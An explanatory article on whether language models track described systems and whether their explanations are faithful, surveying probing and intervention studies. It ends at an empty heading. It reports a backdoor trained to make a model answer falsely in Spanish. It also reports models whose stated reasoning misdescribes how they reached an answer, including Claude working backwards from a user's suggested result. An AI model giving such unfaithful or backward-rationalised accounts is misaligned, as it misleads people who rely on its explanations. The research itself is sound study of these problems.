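# Do language models represent a described system when they explain their answers, and how could one check?

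## What it means to represent a described system

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. It writes by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating the step. People often give a model a description of an unfamiliar system, such as the rules of a new board game or the plumbing of an imaginary machine, then ask it questions about the system and ask it to explain its answers. The explanations often fit the description. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, disagree about why. The model may hold something like a working copy of the system, or it may just be good at writing text that suits its answer.

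The idea of a working copy is older than AI. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of outside reality in its head and tries out actions there before taking them. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea from Craik to the present and reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and other well-known researchers thought it obvious that language models contain one. The article itself concludes that they contain "bags of heuristics", or unconnected rules of thumb. Its example is a model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan but did very badly once researchers blocked 1% of the streets, which it could have routed around if it had a consistent street map.

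A *described system* is a set of things with states and rules that the model can get only from its input text. For example, tanks A, B and C hold 6, 2 and 0 litres. Opening valve 1 moves 3 litres from A to B. Opening valve 2 moves 2 litres from B to C, but only if B holds at least 4. The operator opens valve 2, then valve 1, then valve 2 again. How much does C hold?

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
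| Start | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Valve 2 (B is below 4, so nothing moves) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Valve 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Valve 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

C ends with 2 litres. A reader in a hurry might count two openings at two litres each and answer 4. Counting this way is a *shortcut*, a surface rule that often gives the right answer without tracking the system. This shortcut would have given the right answer if B had started with 4 litres.

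The levels at a given moment are the system's *state*. The valve rules, which stay fixed and determine how the levels change, are its *structure*. A language model could represent one without the other. Andreas (2024), in *Language Models as World Models*, compares a map of the solar system with an orrery, a clockwork model turned by a crank. The map shows the planets at a single moment, while the orrery can also show when they will next line up. Andreas put the language models of the time somewhere between the two.

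Suppose now that a model answers "2 litres" and explains:

> Valve 2 did nothing the first time because B held only 2 litres. Opening valve 1 brought B to 5 litres, so valve 2 could pass 2 litres to C the second time.

Every clause is true of the tanks, but none of this settles how the model got to 2. The rule for valve 2 contains the words "2 litres", and a model that simply copied the number from there would have given the same answer. It could then have worked out a good explanation afterwards, with the answer already on the page. So the question of whether the model represents the tanks needs splitting up:

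1. Is the state encoded? Somewhere in the model's internal numbers, is there a record that B holds 5 litres after valve 1 opens?
2. Does the answer use it?
3. Does the explanation use it?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. A model might encode the 5 litres and still answer by copying. It might also compute the answer from the levels but write the explanation from the text alone, much as someone else would if given only the description and the answer.

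### How a transformer reads the description

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes as follows. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network processes each vector separately. The model predicts the next token using only the last token's vector after the final layer, so everything relevant to the answer has to reach that vector.

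The numbers that the model computes along the way are its *activations*. Layers add to a vector and do not overwrite it. If h is the vector at some token as it enters a layer, the layer computes

h′ = h + attention(h and the vectors before it)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

where MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, is the small network. The running total is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as the shared channel through which the parts of a transformer exchange information. A fact that one layer writes into the stream can stay there until a much later layer reads it. Possibly no layer ever does.

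Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. If the text opens with "B holds 2 litres", the vectors at those words cannot reflect anything the operator does afterwards. If the model represents B's later volume of 5 litres, it must do so at a later word, perhaps at "valve 1" in the list of openings or only at the question. It must also link the 5 to B rather than to A or C, which researchers call *binding*.

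### Reading the state out

The standard tool for finding an encoded state is a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a fact about the system from the model's activations. To build one for the tanks, a researcher would write several thousand stories with different levels and valve orders, run the model on each, save the activations at one layer and one word, and fit a linear function that predicts B's level from those activations alone. If the probe predicts B's level correctly in new stories, the level is *decodable*.

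In one philosophical tradition, carrying information about something is enough to represent it, as smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects this informational account with probing, because on this account a successful probe has found a representation.

However, probes can mislead in either direction. A probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task, in which researchers assign random labels to words and see whether the probe learns those too. Scores also need to be compared with a baseline. Andreas reports probes that recovered the contents of beakers of coloured liquid from a small model's activations about 75% of the time, but assuming that no beaker ever changes already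 gives 63%. When a probe fails, the information may still be there. Most probes are linear, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that whether information is linearly decodable is a narrower question than whether it is present.

A further worry is that the fact was lying in the text all along. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, build this worry into a definition. They write W for the system, α for the process that turns it into text, f₁ for the network's computation from the text up to some layer, and φ for a function that reduces the system to a simpler version of itself, such as the three levels. The layer contains a "world model" if some simple function g satisfies

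φ(W) = g(f₁(α(W)))

A language model has a world model of a system if probing its activations gives the same result as looking at the system. The world model is called *learned* if no equally simple function could have read it directly from the text, and *emergent* if none could read it from the output.

The starting levels of the tanks are not learned in this sense, because the description states them as 6, 2 and 0. C's final level is not emergent, because it is the answer. B's level of 5 litres seems a better target because it appears in neither the description nor the answer, but a linear probe might find the 2 and the 3 separately and add them itself. A safer target is whether valve 2 moves anything in a longer story, because that depends on all the openings before it, and no single weighted sum of the stated numbers gives it.

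### Testing whether the model uses it

Even a perfect probe would not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Li and colleagues imagine activations in two parts, where one part contains a world model and the rest of the network reads only from the other. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, make the same distinction across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science. An internal state can carry information that is useful for the task, in a format that later stages could read, and still be *inert*, meaning that the system does not use it.

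*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the image that contain the objects, but replacing the activations there no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. A researcher using only probes would have looked in the wrong layer for the activations that affect the answer.

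To show use, one has to change the activations and watch the output. *Activation patching* does this by copying activations from one run of the model into another. In the tank example, a second story is identical except that B starts empty. Valve 1 then brings B only to 3 litres, valve 2 never moves anything, and C ends at 0. One then runs the original story but, at the words that give B's starting level, pastes in the activations from the second story. If the model uses B's level, its answer should drop from 2 to 0. Neither the shortcut that gives 4 nor copying "2 litres" would produce that drop. Where one pastes matters, because later words may already have picked up the original "2" in layers below the patch. The answer then stays the same even though the model does use B's level.

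*Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. A representation counts as *used* when changing it changes the output in the way its content predicts. If a direction means "B is fuller", using it to raise B's represented starting level from 2 to 3 litres should leave the answer unchanged, while raising it to 4 should make the answer jump to 4, because valve 2 would then work both times. A jump at exactly the predicted level is much less likely to happen by accident than a general drift towards larger numbers.

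Researchers can also delete the information. If w is the direction along which a probe reads some yes-or-no fact, such as whether B holds at least 4 litres, then

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

is the same vector with that direction taken out. Barez and colleagues warn about reading too much into the result. If the model performs as before, it may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. If it performs worse, the deletion may have damaged something else as well.

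The second problem is why researchers use *matched controls*, which are interventions of the same kind and size that lack the content under test. In the patching example, a good control would paste in B's activations from a differently worded story in which B also starts with 2 litres, and the answer should stay at 2. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used random controls on a probe that separates true statements from false ones. They broke the probe down into many small features, switched off those that lined up with it, and compared the effect with switching off random sets. They found that the features that lined up best with the probe need not be the ones driving the model's behaviour, and that the driving features could not be identified from the probe's weights alone.

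### True explanations and faithful ones

The explanation above is a true explanation of the system because it describes the tanks correctly. A *faithful explanation* of the answer, however, states what in fact produced the answer. An explanation can be true or faithful without being both. If the model copied "2 litres" from the valve rule, its explanation is true of the tanks but unfaithful. If another model says 4 and explains that valve 2 opened twice at 2 litres a time, its explanation is wrong about the tanks but may be faithful.

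Readers can check the first kind of correctness against the description, but they cannot tell from the text of an explanation whether it is faithful. Barez and colleagues therefore distinguish explanations that seem reasonable to people from those that reflect the computation. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model that interviews job candidates could rely on race or gender and justify its recommendations on other grounds that sound sensible.

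An explanation can also draw on the state when the answer did not. When the model writes "Valve 2 did nothing the first time", its context contains both the description and its own answer, and it may well only then start tracking the levels. The explanation would then rest on a real representation of the tanks but still be wrong about how the model reached its answer.

### Why the systems are invented

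If the tanks were a common type of boiler, the model could have read hundreds of explanations of it in training, and we could learn little from a good explanation about how it handled this description. The model can't have read explanations of a *fictional system*, one invented for the test. A fictional system also avoids conflicts between the text and the model's memory. Andreas describes telling a smallish model that Sundar Pichai works for Apple, and the model continued that Pichai is the CEO of Google. A student who tried to get a story about a 27-year-old firefighter named Barack Obama failed for the same reason. Andreas says larger models can follow such premises, but a test of state tracking shouldn't depend on how strongly a model remembers real-world facts.

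A model can still use shortcuts when the system is invented. Andreas concedes that in the beaker task, remembering only whether the word "empty" had applied to a beaker predicts a fair share of the right answers. The condition on valve 2 is there so that the shortcut of counting the openings gives a different answer from following the levels.

### What philosophers require

Philosophers have tried to say when an internal state counts as a representation, or even a belief. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires three things: the activations carry information about a property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle get the property wrong. The last requirement matters when a model makes mistakes. Suppose we say that a model answered 4 because it represented B as holding 4 litres at the start, when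 B held less. This explanation requires a state that can be wrong about B and that causes the rest of the network to behave as if B held 4 litres.

Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** What a probe reads out should mostly be true where one would expect the model to be right. For a fictional system, that means true to the description.
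- **Coherence.** The readings should fit together and survive rewording. If B holds 5 litres, "B holds at least 4" should come out true and "B is empty" false.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading should work across subjects, so that a probe for facts about tanks also works for keys in boxes.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation in working out what to write.

They argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone, because too many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, are hard to distinguish from truth on any practical set of test sentences. They cite their own earlier test of a probe that looked accurate on simple facts. Its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

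All four conditions apply to something inside the model. An explanation is output, so by itself it can bear on only two of them, accuracy and coherence, and only indirectly. A correct explanation shows that what the model writes is accurate. If many explanations agree with each other and with the model's answers to related questions, they show *self-consistency*, which is coherence in the outputs. Applying either finding to the activations requires assuming that the text reflects what is inside the model, which is the point in dispute. Even a good explanation cannot establish the other two conditions, because testing uniformity requires comparing internal codes across different systems, and testing use requires an intervention.

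Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that probes can find beliefs, even when a state meets all four conditions. Such a state could be mere acceptance, which means treating something as given for practical purposes without believing it. They argue that telling the two apart requires observing behaviour across many contexts. The objection seems weaker for fictional systems, because the task only requires the model to take tank B's 2 litres as given, not to believe that tank B exists.

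There are three competing views of cases like the tanks. In the first, the model builds an internal representation of the system as it reads and draws on it to explain its answer. In the second, the explanation is a *post-hoc rationalisation*, which the model composes to fit an answer it has already reached, without drawing on what produced that answer. In the third, the model keeps no running state as it reads, and only puts together the part it needs when a question requires it.

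## The view that explanations draw on a model of the system

On the first view, a model that explains its answer about the tanks represents the three levels as it reads the description, updates that representation each time the operator opens a valve, and draws on it for both the answer and the explanation. When the model writes that valve 2 did nothing because B held only 2 litres, the number comes from its representation of B. The alternative, which Andreas calls babbling, is that the model is just very good at the surface statistics of text.

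The experimental case for the view starts with *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), which argues that language models predict text partly through "implicit simulation of entity state" and can learn to do this from text alone. Suppose a story describes a chest with only a key in it and continues "You pick up the key." The chest is now empty, though the story doesn't mention this, so it would make no sense for the player to take an apple out of it next. A model could avoid such a continuation by representing the chest as empty, and the experiments looked for representations of this kind.

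### Beakers and rooms

Li, Nye and Andreas used two language models, BART and T5, and two kinds of text. The Alchemy texts list the contents of several beakers of coloured liquid and then give instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The TextWorld texts are transcripts of a text adventure game in which a player explores rooms and handles objects. The researchers trained the models further on these texts to predict what comes next, without training them to report the state of the beakers or the game. They then froze the models and trained probes on their activations.

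The Alchemy probe tested candidate statements such as "the first beaker has 2 green". It averaged the model's vectors at the words describing the first beaker's starting contents, applied a linear function, and picked the statement whose vector best matched the result. The probe can find the final contents at those early words only because BART and T5 process their input in both directions. Most current models process text only from left to right, so the experiment wouldn't work on them in this form.

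The scores below count how often the probe got everything right about a single entity (for example, one beaker) and about the whole state.

| | Alchemy, per beaker | Alchemy, whole state | TextWorld, per entity | TextWorld, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on a network trained only on these texts | 62.8% | 1.5% | 81.2% | 14.4% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
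| Assume nothing ever changes | 62.7% | 0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guess each entity's most common state | 32.4% | 0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The per-entity scores make the probe look better than it is, because always guessing the most common state gets 81.8% of entities right in TextWorld without any language model. The whole-state scores are more convincing, since nothing else in the table comes close to 53.8%. They also show that the representation is incomplete, because even the T5 probe recovered all the beakers at once only one time in seven. Most of the ability seems to come from training on ordinary text, since a T5 model with no extra training on Alchemy still scored 74.1% per beaker.

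Where the information is located depends on the text. In Alchemy, a probe that read one beaker's contents from the words about another did barely better than the 32.4% baseline. In TextWorld, a probe that read the state of one object, such as the chest, from mentions of another, such as the key, lost only one to three percentage points.

In the more important experiment, the researchers edited the model's representations. They took two texts with the same opening, one ending with an instruction that drains the first beaker and the other with an instruction that drains the second. They ran the model on the first text but replaced its vectors for the second beaker with those from the second text. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but the edited activations should represent both as empty, so the model should stop writing instructions that use either one. After the edit, 75.4% of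 T5's instructions were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

This meets the standard for a *used* representation, since the edit changed the output as its content predicts. But T5 still wrote an impossible instruction about a quarter of the time, and Li, Nye and Andreas left open whether a model's ordinary mistakes come from mistakes in its represented state. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested models' predictions instead of probing their activations, and concluded that the models either did not capture the world state or did not use it.

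### How a model keeps track of what belongs to what

The beaker edit replaced everything at the words for one beaker, so it does not show how a model links a beaker to its contents. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this binding problem in left-to-right models in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* In their main task, the model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and has to answer which city Bob lives in. To do this, the model needs to link Thailand to Bob, as well as register which people and countries the text mentions.

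They proposed that the model attaches *binding IDs*, which work like matching luggage tags:

1. The first person and the first country get one pair of matching tags, and the second person and country get another. The tags depend on the order of the pairs and not on the names.
2. At each name, the model adds the tag to the vector for that name.
3. At each country, it adds the matching tag to the vector for that country.
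4. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

In symbols, for the k-th pair,

vector at the name = f_E(name) + b_E(k)

vector at the country = f_A(country) + b_A(k)

where the f terms carry the content and the b terms are the tags. One cannot observe a tag directly, but one can estimate the difference between two tags. If one subtracts the vectors at first countries from the vectors at second countries and averages over many texts, the countries themselves cancel out and leave b_A(2) − b_A(1).

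Feng and Steinhardt used these differences to swap tags inside LLaMA-30b, a model from Meta with about 30 billion parameters. Without any edit, the model chose the right country at least 99% of the time. When they swapped the tags on the two countries, accuracy fell to between 0% and 3%. Guessing between two countries would have scored about 50%, so a score near zero means the model now gave Alice and Bob each other's countries. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect. Swapping both should restore the original pairs, and accuracy did return to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same length instead changed almost nothing. Damage to the network could not easily produce this pattern, especially the recovery after the double swap.

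Tags estimated from one task also work in others, though less well. In texts with three people, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, the researchers replaced the tags with ones from other tasks. Tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the original task's own tags, and tags from short biographies gave only 47%. One question-answering task involved a different mechanism, so binding IDs are common but not universal.

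A tank has both a capacity and a level, so the model has to keep track of which property a number describes as well as which object it belongs to. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts such as one where Jose was born in Austin and now lives in Berlin. In two models with about 8 billion parameters each, they found that the activations at each city encode both the person and the city's relation to that person. Plotted along two directions, the activations form a grid with one cell for each combination of person and relation. Shifting an activation from one relation to the next made the model favour the city in the neighbouring cell, while disturbing random directions had little or no effect. They did not study how a model builds the grid, or how it reassigns the cells when something changes its role partway through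 a text.

### Turning activations into statements

If a model tags its facts, one should be able to read off whole statements. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a method for this using short texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. Probes first detect the names, countries, occupations and foods word by word. The method then matches each country, occupation or food to the name with the closest binding information and returns statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

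The researchers trained the probes only on texts made from a simple template, then tested them on short stories with the same facts and on Spanish translations of the stories. They also asked the model directly about each fact. To make the model answer wrongly, they put "Always answer the opposite" in front of the text in one setting. In another, they trained a *backdoor* into the model, so that it gave false answers whenever the text was in Spanish. The table gives the share of texts for which all six facts were identified correctly.

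| Text | Model's answers | Statements read from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 100% | 97% |
| Template, told to answer the opposite | 7% | 98% |
| Story | 93% | 55% |
| Story, told to answer the opposite | 4% | 55% |
| Spanish story | 40% | 26% |
| Spanish story, with backdoor | 0% | 9% |

On ordinary texts, the probes did worse than asking the model. They are useful when the model's answers go wrong, because the instruction to answer the opposite hardly affected the probes. The 9% score in the backdoor setting requires all six facts to be right. On a more lenient measure of overlap with the true facts, the probes scored 0.68 and the model's answers scored 0.

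These cases separate the facts the model encodes from the answer it gives. If the probes were only detecting what the model was about to write, their statements should have been wrong when its answers were. The first two settings are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model can hardly give the opposite of the right answer without first working out the right answer.

A third case avoids this problem because nobody asked for wrong answers or trained the model to give them. The text indirectly makes clear, for example, that the nurse is male and the CEO is female, and the model must give the CEO's gender. The model answered correctly 100% of the time when the text fitted the stereotype but only 56% when it did not, while the probe scored 93% and 83%. Dai and colleagues estimated these accuracies from the original charts. Feng and colleagues concluded that bias affects both how the model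 binds the facts and how it answers from them. Dai and colleagues' own probe scored 95% and 94% on the same model, which would mean that nearly all the bias is in how the model answers.

This result is mixed for the first view. It supports the claim that the model has a representation of what it read, often a more accurate one than its answers reflect. It also shows that the model can write things that contradict that representation, so its explanations might contradict it too.

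The method also has narrow limits. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that such probes cannot detect a statement that researchers did not anticipate, because they choose the possible statements in advance. The measure of binding also did not reliably distinguish the second person from the third in texts about three people.

### How the answer gets fetched

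In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the whole process from story to answer. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. If the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the right answer is "coffee"; if it is asked about Bob's belief, the right answer is "unknown".

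They first wrote down a procedure that would solve the task:

1. Number the characters, the containers and the drinks in order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are each number 1 of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each number 2.
2. At each drink, store the numbers of its character and container (the *address*) together with the drink's own number (the *payload*).
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, carry their numbers to the end of the prompt (the *pointer*). Find the drink with the matching address and bring back its number, which is 2.
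4. Use that number as a new pointer to find the second drink, and bring back the word "coffee".

Steps 3 and 4 are the *lookbacks*. For each variable in the procedure, the researchers looked for activations in Meta's Llama-3-70B that play the same part. They tested whether swapping those activations between two stories changed the model's answer just as swapping the variable would change the procedure's answer. They ran each test on 80 cases that the model had already answered correctly.

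The best of these tests concerns step 4. A second story uses new drinks and puts Carla and her cup first, so the right answer is tea, which is drink number 1. The researchers copied the activations at the last word of this prompt into the run on the original story. If these activations already hold the drink itself, the model should answer "tea". If they hold only its number, the model should look up drink number 1 in the original story and answer "beer". That would be odd, because beer is the wrong answer to the original question and does not appear in the second story. Copying any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer". Copying a layer after 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. So the model seems to hold the drink's number first and fetch the word between layers 52 and 56.

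Other swaps showed where the earlier steps happen. The numbers assigned to the characters and containers are held at the words for them in layers 20 to 34, and the addresses and payloads are held at the words for the drinks, most clearly in layers 33 to 38. If the story adds that one character can see the other, a further lookback brings in information about what the observed character did. Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what information this lookback retrieves, because the stories have only two characters.

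The model stores the addresses before it reaches any question. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is useful because a model in training has no access to the text that comes next, so it helps to make facts easy to find later. This fits the first view's claim that models build something as they read. But the mechanism they found looks more like an index to the story than a model of the restaurant, because the last step copies the word "coffee" from the text. An index would not be enough for the tanks, because the description never mentions that B holds 5 litres after valve 1 opens, and the model has to work the number out. In the restaurant stories, each container is filled once and keeps its drink. Of the experiments so far, only the beakers and rooms involved states that change, and *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that a much larger model than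 T5 fails to keep a full record of such changes.

### Could the probe have learned the task?

Anyone who doubts the first view can object that a probe is itself a trained model. The activations preserve a good deal of the wording, and a probe with enough training examples might learn to work out the state from that. Its accuracy would then reflect its own ability and not the language model's. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose work depends on their skill as well as their materials. Their control tasks, with random labels, measure the skill. As Barez and colleagues write it,

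selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A probe that can learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones has low selectivity, so its success is weak evidence about what the model represents. On one of Hewitt and Liang's grammatical tasks, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. This is one reason to prefer simple probes.

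Random labels do not rule out every shortcut. In the tank stories, C never loses any water, so a probe could predict C's level fairly well from position in the story alone. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Early activations work more often than late ones, so the control shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position. A probe therefore can't beat the control by using position alone. All 50 probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

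Low selectivity isn't decisive either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real task. The control task gave each word the same random label wherever it appeared, so activations that record which word is present already contain much of what the probe needs. The control score therefore can't be attributed entirely to the probe's ability to learn the task.

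In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) use text generated by a process they know exactly, so they can specify in advance which hidden variables a model would have to represent. A fictional system offers the same advantage, since its inventor knows every rule.

Interventions are a more direct reply to the objection, because researchers measure the language model's own output. They made the model treat two beakers as empty, and swapped Alice's country with Bob's, without training a classifier. But the objection still applies when researchers use training to find the intervention, because the intervention can then fit its test too closely, just as a probe can. Feng and colleagues compared their method with one that searched for whatever swap worked best in texts about two people. In texts about three people, the swaps it found worked for the first and second person but not for the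 second and third.

Another version of the objection concerns the language model rather than the probe. The model may represent only what its task requires. Li, Cao and Cheung, in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, give the example of objects in boxes. A model that only has to count the objects doesn't need to represent which ones they are, but without that information it cannot predict what happens when someone moves a particular object, such as a key. In their experiments, models had to plan how to move objects between containers. Those that planned reasonably well tended to represent only the parts of the state they needed to choose the next action. Li, Cao and Cheung suggest that this explains why some earlier studies found world states represented in models and others did not.

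This version seems harder to answer, and it matters more for explanations than for answers. To say how much C holds at the end, a model needs a running total for C and a way to determine whether valve 2 works each time. To explain the answer, it also needs the amounts B held at the first and last openings, which were 2 and 5 litres. If it kept only what the answer required, it would have to recover those amounts when asked why.

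### From answers to explanations

The models in these experiments named a country, a gender or a drink, or wrote the next instruction. None was asked to explain anything. The case for the first view therefore depends on the findings about answers also holding for explanations.

The extension is reasonable because a model writes an explanation the same way it writes an answer, one word at a time, with access to the same activations from the description. To write "because Bob lives in Thailand", it has to choose Thailand over France, and it could do this by matching tags, as it does when answering a direct question. If so, swapping the tags should make the explanation, like the answer, put Bob in France. The studies above did not test this prediction. Even if it held, it would show only that explanations draw on the represented facts, not that they give the real cause of the answer. A model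 may also use states that it cannot put into words.

An explanation also usually comes after the answer, so the model may be able to work backwards from its answer of "2 litres" to a matching explanation about valves.

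## The view that explanations are composed after the answer

Once a model has written that tank C holds 2 litres, its context contains the description, the question and that answer. On the second view, the model needs nothing else to write the explanation. It has to produce text that a reader would accept as a reason for 2 litres, and nothing about how it works forces that text to draw on whatever produced the 2.

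*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) gives the strongest form of the argument. To explain an answer, the model runs again, predicting one word after another, with the answer now part of its input. A real explanation would have to refer to the training data, parameters or activations behind the answer. If the model cannot access that information while it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect it, even by luck. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may make them more consistent with each other, but Sarkar thinks it changes nothing else. One example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers checked the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were.

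While writing its explanation E, a model can still read the vectors at earlier words, including the one from which it predicted the answer O. It could therefore use some of what produced the answer, so Sarkar's conclusion that this is impossible in theory seems too strong. But this doesn't refute the weaker claim that nothing makes the model do so. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, repeat Sarkar's point about access and add that developers optimise models to give coherent and helpful responses. That optimisation would make explanations convincing whether or not they were faithful.

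*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) replies that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that would make sense of the answer, not a trace of activations, and that "B held only 2 litres" is a good reason. This is probably true of most people. But the second view also predicts good reasons of this kind, so the reply doesn't count against it.

The same paper points out that people have no access to the mechanism behind their own answers either. The classic evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices using general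 theories about what causes choices, without consulting any memory of the process. In several of their experiments, people who had only read a description of the experiment predicted much the same mistaken reasons as the participants gave.

Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to access. The comparison with outsiders is also less useful in the tank example, because a model that remembered how it got its answer and an outsider who worked out the levels from the description would both say that B held 2 litres.

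### Early tests of written reasoning

Models often write out their reasoning, called *chain of thought*, before they answer. In 2023 two groups tested whether this reasoning was faithful. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues put examples into the prompt that biased the model towards a particular answer. The model's answers followed the bias, but in its reasoning the model justified them on other grounds and did not mention the examples.

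Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used ordinary questions without such tricks. They cut off a 175-billion-parameter model's written reasoning after each sentence and asked for the answer at that point. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

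In a second test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6% and picked the wrong option, so it was clearly using the written reasoning. The two tests ranked the tasks in nearly the same order.

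Reliance on the reasoning also depended on model size. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, the reasoning made less difference in larger models and on easier sums. A model that can already solve the problem relies less on the written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues stress that they had no independent way of knowing how the model reached its answers, so an answer that depends on the reasoning might still have other causes that the reasoning omits.

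### How a model adds 36 and 59

To compare an explanation with its cause, one needs to look inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke its activations down into *features*, which are patterns that respond to recognisable properties of the text, and drew maps of which features contributed to a given output. For 36 + 59, the map shows two paths running in parallel:

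1. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
2. The other path works out the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and from there to "the sum ends in 5".

A number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word and a brief account of how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The map for the 95 contained the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the schoolbook method for this conversation.

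The reply describes a correct way to add and is partly accurate, since the model did combine the 6 with the 9. But the map has no carrying step, and it includes a rough estimate that the reply leaves out. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas training shaped its method of adding directly, without anyone describing that method. Other models also seem to add without carrying. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helices. According to *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience*, later Claude models still say that they carry the one.

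The explanation here is true but unfaithful, though this is a favourable case for the second view. Carrying appears in many school texts, so the model had a ready-made explanation to imitate, which it would not have for a fictional system. The question was also about the model's own method, whereas a question about why C holds 2 litres is about valves and levels. A model might represent those well without representing how it does arithmetic. The researchers mapped how the model produced the answer, but not how it produced the explanation, so the case does not show what the model drew on when it wrote about carrying.

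Another example from the same work shows a model working backwards. Claude had to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. The user claimed to have got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, and the map shows that it got this by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's suggested result, Claude's steps changed to lead to the new one. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, which it could do, its written steps matched the map and a wrong suggestion did not change its result. Similarly, a model could start from "2 litres" and choose levels for B that lead there, and it would be more likely to do so if it couldn't follow the valves.

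### Answers that come before the reasoning

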